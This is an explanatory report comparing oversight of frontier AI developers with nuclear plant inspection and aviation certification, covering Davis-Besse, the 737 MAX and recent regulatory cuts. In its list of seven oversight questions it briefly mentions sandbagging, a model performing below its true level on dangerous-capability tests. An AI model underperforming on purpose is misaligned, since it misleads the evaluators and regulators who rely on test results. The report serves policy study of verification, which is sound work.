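# Inspection of frontier AI developers compared with nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals

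## What does an inspector do that a reader of documents cannot?

In an inspection, public officials use a legal right to examine a business. Governments rely on inspection in industries where a hidden fault can kill people. Nuclear regulators send inspectors to power plants, aviation authorities examine aircraft designs and the factories that build them, and drug regulators visit the sites where companies make medicines. In artificial intelligence, governments and the public have mostly relied on documents that frontier AI developers write about their own safety practices. These developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People disagree about whether anyone now checks what the developers write and whether a public inspectorate should, partly because they use the same words for different things.

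### Licence, inspection, audit, documents, verification

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it. For instance, a power company may not run a reactor until the nuclear regulator has licensed it. *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), a guide for governments from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, largely leaves out licensing because it happens before operations start. The guide covers what officials do afterwards.

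The OECD defines inspection as any visit or check that authorised officials make of products, premises, activities or documents. This covers a drug inspector who walks onto a factory floor and asks for the records of one batch, but also an official at a desk who reads a form the company sent in. The definition is too broad to help much with AI, where the dispute is about whether reading forms is enough. An inspecting regulator, in the narrower sense needed here, is a public body whose staff can by law examine a firm's sites, records, products and people without the firm's consent.

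An audit can look much like an inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, so that others can trust the organisation's information or its compliance with a standard. For example, an accounting firm that compares a company's accounts with its bank statements is doing an audit. The auditor is usually a private firm hired by the company it examines, so its access comes from a contract.

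Documentary oversight relies on what a firm writes about itself. For example, an official might read a developer's published safety policy and check that it has a section on each subject the law lists. She may catch many problems this way, including missing sections and documents that contradict each other.

Verification means checking a firm's statement against evidence that the firm did not select. (Brundage and colleagues use the word a little more loosely, to mean confirming that a specific claim is true.) The clearest example comes from nuclear weapons control, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material themselves and compare the result with what the state declared, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to accept such checks solely for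 verification (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). The agency has to establish that each declaration is both correct and complete, and completeness is harder to establish, for companies as much as for states.

### What developers write about themselves

Definitions of the frontier vary. Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential earlier paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), counts highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The first definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing in advance which models will be dangerous.

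The companies produce three main kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set danger levels. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in 2024. A system card, or model report, comes with a particular model and describes how the company tested it, what the model could do and which safeguards the company added. In an incident report, the company tells an authority about something that went wrong.

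Lawmakers have largely relied on such documents. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law.

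Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, system cards differed widely in how they reported outside testing, often left out the methods and sometimes did not name the testers. Readers could rarely work out from public information exactly how a test was run, or whether the company had softened or withheld a bad result. Telling companies to publish more would help only partly, because some of the missing detail is confidential for good reason. For example, a full account of how a model might assist with a biological weapon would be useful to someone who wanted to build one.

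An inspector can also check whether a developer has reported all its incidents. An official who sees only what developers submit cannot tell an unreported incident from no incident. The EU's AI Act requires the providers of the most powerful models to report incidents. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, and has not said whether it told the EU authorities about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason, so the silence is not necessarily a sign of bad faith.

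### Three ways for a safety document to be wrong

Suppose a developer writes that it tests every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before any employee may use it. The simplest failure is that nobody ran the test, perhaps because the deadline was close or the responsible team had moved on to something else. Brundage and colleagues describe commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early, which might lead a team to skip a test without anyone deciding to deceive. An inspector can ask for the test logs and ask the person who supposedly ran the test to describe what happened.

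A company's practice can also drift from its written policy without anyone lying. The company may follow the policy at first, but then an engineer loosens a filter, gives the model a new tool or routes some users' requests to a different model. Any one of these changes can alter the risk while the document stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. To catch drift, someone has to compare the settings now running with the documented ones, and repeat the comparison later.

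The remaining failure is a false record, such as a log entry or test score that does not match what happened. It is the hardest to catch because the obvious evidence is itself false, so the checker needs a second source. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to get one: re-running a sample of the company's own tests, examining how it allocated its computing power, and taking a statistical signature of the audited model to see whether customers are using the same one.

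Even these may not be enough against a determined deceiver. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, they spend at least several months and use internal logs and interviews across the company. Audits at both levels can find honest errors but are unlikely to expose deliberate deception. The upper two levels are meant to expose it, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was yet feasible. A right of entry alone would not enable inspectors to tell whether a log was genuine. Auditing has also failed in finance, where it is much older. The energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard both had auditors, and Brundage and colleagues treat the two collapses as a warning about auditors who earn most of their money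 from a few large clients.

### The seven questions

Whether an oversight regime can catch these failures depends on the answers to seven practical questions. Each addresses a particular kind of wrong statement that would otherwise go undetected.

1. **Can officials get in without consent?** If they cannot, the statements that escape checking will tend to be those of the firms with most to hide, since they have most reason to refuse or to attach conditions. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, describes outside evaluators working with AI companies on a "limited, precarious and often remote basis". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised one such team desks, access badges and the right to publish its key findings. The offer was generous, but a company that issues an invitation can also withdraw it.

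2. **Do they choose what to examine?** Otherwise a true statement about the company's best-behaved product passes for a statement about the whole company. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and variants with looser guardrails for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake portfolio blindness. Internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model before or without public release, is especially easy to leave off the list.

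3. **Do they see raw records and the product itself, or only summaries?** A developer might write that its model gave testers no meaningful help with making a weapon. If someone scored the test wrongly, the error is in the logs and the sentence reads just as well as before. Only a person with the logs, or with the model and time to repeat the test, can find it.

4. **Are visits unannounced or continuous?** When the firm knows the date, a statement needs to be true only on that day. Surprise is the remedy for conditions that a firm has staged for the visit, while continuous monitoring deals with drift after the inspector has gone home.

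5. **Can they question staff?** "Our safety team approved the release" can be literally true of a team that had one afternoon to read the file. Interviews let auditors compare how people actually make decisions with how the policy describes it. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, points to bank supervisors, who can interview employees at every level. He wants similar officials for AI, with wide rights to information and wide discretion over how to use it, an approach known as supervision.

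6. **Do they have enough competent people?** Some statements are wrong in ways that a generalist would never notice. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the testers prompted it badly or that the model performed below its true level, which researchers call sandbagging. The OECD wants inspectors to have training in inspection as well as in the technical subject. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough AI specialists, and prefer private auditors under public oversight. Wills concedes the gap in pay but thinks that public service and real decision-making power would attract some good people anyway.

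7. **Can they stop the activity?** Promises are what survive without this power. "We will pause if the model crosses this threshold" is a statement about the future, and no record can verify it today. A statement that officials have already found to be false may survive too, if the finding costs the company nothing. Wills would let supervisors delay a release, require changes to a model and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

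Few regimes will earn a plain yes or no on all of these. The OECD recommends grades for the same reason in its toolkit for judging inspection systems, and it asks for evidence of what happens in practice as well as what the law provides. A power that no official has ever used should probably count for something, but for less than one that officials have used on firms. The same body can also score well on one question and poorly on another. For example, an authority might have the power to halt a release but know only what the company wrote, while an auditor with excellent access might lack that power.

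A good inspection score does not guarantee a safe product. The OECD points out that food inspectors neither cook the food nor eat it, and can only try to influence the people who do. It is therefore difficult to credit inspectors with a fall in illness or blame them for a rise. Anyone trying to show that inspecting AI companies works would face the same difficulty.

### The claim that nobody inspects

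Critics often say that no regulator inspects frontier AI. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, looks for oversight that "doesn't depend on the industry's permission". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), asks for independent assurance from the government that companies are meeting federal safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues were already discussing supervisory authorities and licences in 2023.

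Anthropic has suggested a testing regime modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The institute criticized OpenAI's plan for specifying the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor institutions on which the rest of the plan depended.

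The narrow version of the critics' claim is that no public body can examine a frontier developer without its consent. This seems close to right for the United States, because the state laws rely heavily on the companies' own documents. The claim needs qualifying for Europe, where the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, has had the power to evaluate models since August 2026.

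Two government bodies that test advanced models, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have examined some before release, so companies are not the only ones checking their models. Brundage and colleagues report that these bodies found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Such testing goes further than reading documents, but it is less than inspection because the officials' access depended on the developers' agreement.

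## How do resident inspectors at nuclear plants check what the operator says?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's nuclear power plants and keeps at least two of its own inspectors at each one. When an operator writes that a backup pump works, a resident inspector can look at the pump, read its test records and ask the mechanic about it.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

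The NRC's predecessor began placing inspectors at plants in June 1974 as a trial, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC's commissioners adopted the idea in 1977, and 20 resident inspectors started work in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made resident inspectors seem much more necessary, but at first it also slowed their placement. That September the NRC had 40 at plants, short of its goal of 49, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

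The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites, according to its 2022 background note. Many have engineering or science degrees, and some served in the Navy's nuclear programme. Each must pass an exam before a board of at least three people, then take refresher training every three years on the type of reactor at their plant.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, gives resident inspectors their right of entry. Once inspectors have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules, operators must give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*. Such warnings would make it hard for a resident who comes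 to work every day to surprise anyone.

One commenter on the access rule objected that it allowed searches without a warrant, which the Supreme Court had restricted in 1978. The NRC replied that every licence holder has consented in advance to lawful inspection. An operator that wanted to withdraw its consent would, in effect, have to stop running a reactor.

Inspectors who live near a plant for years may come to see it the way its managers do. The NRC therefore reassigns them after at most seven years, discourages them from socializing with plant employees, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors.

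### An ordinary week

Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch operators at work. They walk through the plant, observe tests and repairs of important equipment, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They also read the plant's corrective action documents, in which the operator records its own problems and how it fixed them. They do some of this work at weekends or outside normal hours.

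Suppose the night shift logs that it tested an emergency diesel generator and that the generator started in time. A resident can compare the entry with the instrument readings, or stand beside the generator during the next test. If nobody had run the test, she would probably find out fairly quickly. Residents can also catch gradual departures from the plant's procedures. In an equipment alignment inspection, they walk along a safety system and check that its valves and switches are in the positions the procedures require.

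Residents know one plant well but can't be specialists in everything, so the NRC's regional offices send teams to examine subjects such as engineering, radiation protection and security. Until this year's changes, the largest engineering inspection took six people and about 490 hours. Engineering teams look for design flaws that the operator may have introduced by accident and that nobody would notice walking through the building.

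### How a defect becomes a coloured finding

Since April 2000 the NRC has organised this work under the Reactor Oversight Process. King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that people had criticised its earlier assessment system as inconsistent and highly subjective.

The process starts with baseline inspection, the minimum that every plant receives however well it performs. It covers seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones: preventing events that could start an accident, the systems that respond to one, the barriers that hold in radioactive material, emergency planning, the radiation safety of workers, that of the public, and protection against sabotage. Before the recent cuts, baseline inspection took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors. This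 is roughly one person's working year, which is less than one might guess from the presence of two residents and visiting teams. (It counts direct inspection only.)

Operators also report performance indicators to the NRC, such as the number of unexpected reactor shutdowns. This part of the inspection regime is documentary oversight, since it relies on numbers the firm supplies. Inspectors had a separate procedure for checking them against the plant's records.

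When an inspector finds that the operator has fallen short, the NRC first decides whether the problem is more than minor. The inspection report omits minor problems, though the operator must still fix them. The NRC then assesses how serious a larger problem is, usually by estimating its effect on core damage frequency. This is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year severe enough to damage the nuclear fuel. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000, a fleet of 1,000 identical reactors would have about one such accident a century.

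Analysts estimate the frequency by listing the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and combining how often each occurs with the chance that the safety systems then fail. The colour of a finding depends on how much the operator's failing increased the result. The thresholds are in the NRC's Inspection Manual Chapter 0609:

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Safety significance |
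|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

For example, a broken pump might raise a reactor's core damage frequency from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year. If the operator leaves it broken for a month, the increase of 9 in 100,000 per year lasts a twelfth of a year, which adds about 7.5 in a million to the chance of core damage. That makes the finding white. If the pump had been broken for two months, the finding would be yellow. The NRC uses separate criteria for subjects that this calculation doesn't suit, such as security and emergency planning.

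The colours determine how much inspection the plant gets. A plant with only green results receives baseline inspection. One or two white results lead to an extra inspection, in which the NRC checks whether the operator has understood and fixed the cause. A yellow result, or several whites, leads to a broader inspection. After a red result or several yellows, a large team may review how the whole plant is run. If the NRC judges a plant's overall performance unacceptable, the plant is not allowed to operate.

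The NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its best oversight category for 2025 and the other five in the next, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This may be because the plants are well run or because the inspectors are undemanding, and the colour ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Davis-Besse

The worst known failure of this system happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid ate a hole in the top of the reactor while inspectors were on site. GAO, Congress's audit agency, investigated the case in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

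In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head, a steel cap about six inches thick. They found it by chance while repairing one of the vertical tubes that pass through the head, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Some of the tubes had cracked and leaked cooling water containing boric acid, which had corroded the steel, probably for several years. The cavity reached a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold back the pressure and had started to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

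Inspectors had seen signs of the problem at least two years earlier. GAO reprints a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head that the resident inspector saw during the refuelling shutdown of 2000. Residents also knew that boric acid was clogging the plant's air monitors. GAO found that they did not realise what these signs could mean and so did not fully report them.

The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, put more of the blame on managers. Bell (2004) wrote in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that the resident had reported the conditions to his regional manager, but the information never reached the other regional managers who should have evaluated it. Headquarters had also not told the regional offices what it required of operators on such matters. Bell thought better-informed inspectors would have recognised the significance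 of a report in the plant's own files.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* reached a similar conclusion. It found that the NRC, the plant and the industry had not followed up on experience at other reactors, that the plant had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had not put together the information it already held. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry had concluded in 1993 that a leak would be detected before it did serious damage, and the NRC had agreed. GAO found that the NRC carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer.

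The inspectors had access and had even seen the evidence, but nobody who saw it understood it. Their access was also physically limited, because a thorough check of the vessel head requires a shutdown. Between shutdowns, a resident depends on the operator's account of the head's condition almost as much as an official in Washington does.

That account was false. After cracked tubes turned up at another plant, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their own tubes by the end of 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy argued for waiting until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but compromised on mid-February. The Inspector General found that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern about the cost to FirstEnergy, as ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reported.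 The NRC (2003) called the Inspector General's report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable, because the NRC had written down so little of its reasoning. However, GAO's consultants found that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted.

Within days of the discovery, the NRC sent a special inspection team that included a resident from the plant. It rated the finding red in 2003 and did not let the reactor restart until March 2004. It did not propose a fine, of $5.45 million, until April 2005, five years after the resident saw the rust. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about the plant's safety.

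The NRC's senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required more extensive examinations of vessel heads and trained inspectors to recognise the signs of leaks. GAO thought these steps made another case of severe vessel head corrosion unlikely any time soon, but that the NRC still had no good way to detect declining safety at a plant early.

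### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now reducing inspection by more than at any time since the current system began. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, told it to make oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 told it to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators. In July 2025 it began directing inspectors to examine the minimum number of items that each procedure allows, where they had previously aimed for an average number. In February 2026 King proposed much larger changes, with these effects on the yearly hours at a typical site:

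| Area of inspection | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March with some changes (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). King had proposed holding the new 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners chose every three years. They also kept a smaller version of an inspection he wanted to end, in which a team from outside the plant checks how well the operator finds and fixes its own problems. Together these changes would bring the total closer to 1,160 hours, though the NRC still describes the cut as 38% in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

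King argues that plants have become safer while inspection hours have hardly changed. Events that could have led towards core damage have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and unexpected shutdowns since 2020 have happened at about half the rate of the system's first five years. He also argues that some inspections rarely find anything important. Over ten years, inspections of how operators handle their own problems produced 972 findings. Only 12 were white, and the visiting team found none of those 12.

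Commissioner Crowell thought this argument misunderstood the team's purpose. He wrote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the team is there to check that the operator can catch problems before they become serious, so a lack of serious findings does not show that the team failed. He also noted that hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, which makes the earlier level look less constant than King suggested. Crowell supported most of the cuts but called an annual engineering inspection essential. The majority disagreed, and the chairman, Ho Nieh, thought inspectors could sample engineering work through other procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

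Crowell seems right about the team, and his point applies more widely. Davis-Besse also performed well on paper, so the NRC inspected it less. King lists the risks that inspectors will miss hidden flaws and notice declining performance later. He even recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing survey data and the industry's record. Still, dangerous events have fallen a lot, and 25 years of better maintenance and equipment probably justify some reduction in inspection.

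Some of the changes also move the NRC from checking operators' statements towards accepting them. It is abolishing the separate procedure for verifying performance indicators, and inspectors will cover the most important parts in other work. King's reason is that inspectors had found few errors that mattered. But operators reported the indicators knowing that someone would check them, so the checks may partly explain why there were few such errors.

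The new rules also generally require a problem to have had some actual effect before it counts as more than minor. A loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment working will no longer appear in a public inspection report. Crowell warned that an unknown share of problems will now appear only in the operator's own files. The NRC expects fewer documented findings as a result, so a fall in findings will be poor evidence that plants have improved.

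The NRC is also changing its security drills, in which a mock attack force tries to get past a plant's guards. By 2028 it will stop leading the drills and will instead observe while operators run them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Observers can still see a poor defence, but the operator will have more say over how hard the drill is.

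The NRC plans to review the effects by December 2028. In September 2026 it proposed a further overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules. In a letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

### The seven questions

1. **Can officials get in without consent?** Yes. Operators accept inspection as a condition of the licence, and residents need no invitation on the day.

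2. **Do they choose what to examine?** Mostly. Written procedures set the subjects and the number of items, but inspectors pick the particular pump, repair or fire area. King expects them to have more discretion under the new system, and less time in which to use it.

3. **Do they see raw records and the product itself?** Yes, except for parts that nobody can reach while the reactor is running. The NRC will do more inspections remotely where it thinks documents and interviews are enough. It has designed one of the new radiation inspections so that inspectors can do all of it from elsewhere.

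4. **Are visits unannounced or continuous?** Both, for residents. Operators know about the large team inspections in advance, since these take considerable preparation on both sides.

5. **Can they question staff?** Yes, and employees can also bring safety allegations to the residents, who are in the building and don't report to the plant's management.

6. **Do they have enough competent people?** This is the weakest answer. The NRC lost about 500 staff on balance between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly to voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, though that was an improvement on earlier years, according to Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*. The NRC also missed its target for completing baseline inspections that year, which Aird attributes to the government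 shutdown. Residents will now take over some work from regional specialists, and the commissioners have ordered extra training for them. At Davis-Besse the residents' trouble was that they did not recognise what they saw, so this training matters a great deal.

7. **Can they stop the activity?** Yes. The NRC can order a shutdown if a plant breaks the conditions of its licence and poses an undue risk to the public. An individual resident has to persuade the agency first. In 2001 the NRC had an order drafted for Davis-Besse and chose not to issue it.

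## How does aviation certification work when the manufacturer does much of the checking?

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new Boeing model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design, the factory's system for building it, and each finished aircraft. Boeing employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement known as delegation.

### Three approvals

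A type certificate approves a design. The FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets each one, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. If the design has a feature that the rules don't foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The company then submits drawings, analyses and test reports. FAA engineers review a share of these and witness some of the tests, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. The FAA's *How it Works* divides the process into seven phases. The 737 MAX 10, which the FAA approved in October 2026, took nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Boeing (2026).

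Much of the paperwork consists of safety assessments. Engineers list the ways a system could fail and grade the severity of each failure, with catastrophic as the worst grade. More severe failures have to be rarer. A catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one. A company that grades a failure too low can therefore get approval for a design with too little backup.

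A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate, which mostly concerns the changed parts. The FAA certified the 737 MAX this way, as an amendment to a design it first approved in 1967.

A production certificate allows a company to build copies of an approved design. The company has to document its quality system, including how it controls suppliers, inspects work and deals with defective parts. The FAA then audits that system, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. A record attached to the certificate lists the models the company may build. New factory space also needs approval. In November 2026 the FAA added the 737 to the certificate for Boeing's plant in Everett, Washington, but Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver 737s from there (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

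An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. The company presents the finished aircraft with records showing that it matches the approved design, and an inspector checks the records and the aircraft's condition. A company with a production certificate is entitled to the airworthiness certificate "without further showing", though the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. The final check depends heavily on the factory keeping honest and complete records.

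### Boeing employees who sign for the FAA

Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, the FAA authorises a unit inside a company to do certification work on the agency's behalf. Members of Boeing's unit can find that a part meets the rules or issue an airworthiness certificate. The FAA decides which findings to delegate. FAA (2026) describes the unit as an independent group within Boeing, but Boeing pays its members.

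The FAA delegates mainly because there is too much work for its own staff. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. It also delegates because the people who best understand a new flight-control system are usually the ones who designed it.

Boeing's unit members depend on the company for their careers, so they have a conflict of interest like that of a private assessor paid by an AI developer. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

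Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes and found that public bodies were heavily involved at every step in aviation, from designing the checks to judging the evidence. That seems to overstate the public role a little, because Boeing employees collect and judge much of the evidence on the FAA's behalf. Still, flying in the United States is very safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar approval scheme for AI, cites only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. That figure predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people. It also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed the worst certification failure of the period, because they happened abroad.

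### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. The software countered this by tilting the horizontal part of the tail without any command from the pilots. Boeing first described to the FAA a version that acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the requirement that the aircraft be experiencing high g-forces, so a single sensor could activate the system.

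The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but many of its staff had an outdated understanding of what the system did. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing how MCAS had changed. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change anyway, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. As at Davis-Besse, some of the information was inside the agency but did not reach the people who needed it.

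Some of the silence was deliberate. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The officials had left MCAS out of their report on pilot training, so airlines' manuals left it out too. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, having promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed time in a simulator. (A jury acquitted the one pilot who stood trial.)

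Boeing had also rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and called the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee found that at least four members of Boeing's ODA unit knew about this session, and found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

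The official investigations disagreed about how far to blame delegation. The House committee (2020) blamed it heavily, citing conflicts of interest in Boeing's unit and FAA managers who had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, thought that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently engaged, but found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. It also noted that the FAA office overseeing Boeing's ODA unit of about 1,500 people had a staff of about 45. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the delegation system in 2020.

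The international panel's account fits the evidence best, but it slightly understates how much delegation contributed to the failure. FAA engineers couldn't have examined a change they had never heard about, even if the agency had delegated none of the findings. However, the FAA relied on unit members to report what was happening inside Boeing, and some of them knew about the problem and didn't tell the agency.

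The FAA had full legal power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but did not use it because its staff did not understand what they were approving. A regulator that licensed AI models could easily make the same mistake if a developer expanded a model's capabilities after submitting the safety tests.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, even though it now understood the danger better. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it judged that this warning was enough while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the aircraft in March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than most other countries.

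### The 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and keep that information up to date. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The act also gave the FAA a say in who joins an ODA unit, assigned FAA advisers to the unit's members, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those members.

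The next approvals reflect these changes. The FAA certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade, and reports that its staff "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). It also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the structure around it. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10's approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

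This care has slowed certification. Boeing once expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023 and now expects to do so in 2027, with 1,555 on order, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Technical problems as well as the reform contributed to the delay.

Delegation remained a weak point. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation against members harder but still possible.

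### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space where some airlines have an extra exit. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place, according to the Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production*.

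In September 2023 workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that a supplier's mechanics could repair some rivets next to it. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection once the plug was back in place, but nobody made one. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever removed a plug, and that person was on holiday at the time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, relied partly on a photograph that Boeing employees had texted each other. It showed the plug back in place with no bolts in the three visible positions.

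Too much delegation cannot explain why a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. The FAA had taken over issuing all MAX airworthiness certificates in 2019, so its own inspectors cleared this jet in 2023. By then the cabin lining covered the plug, and an inspector who checked the paperwork would have found no record that anyone had opened it.

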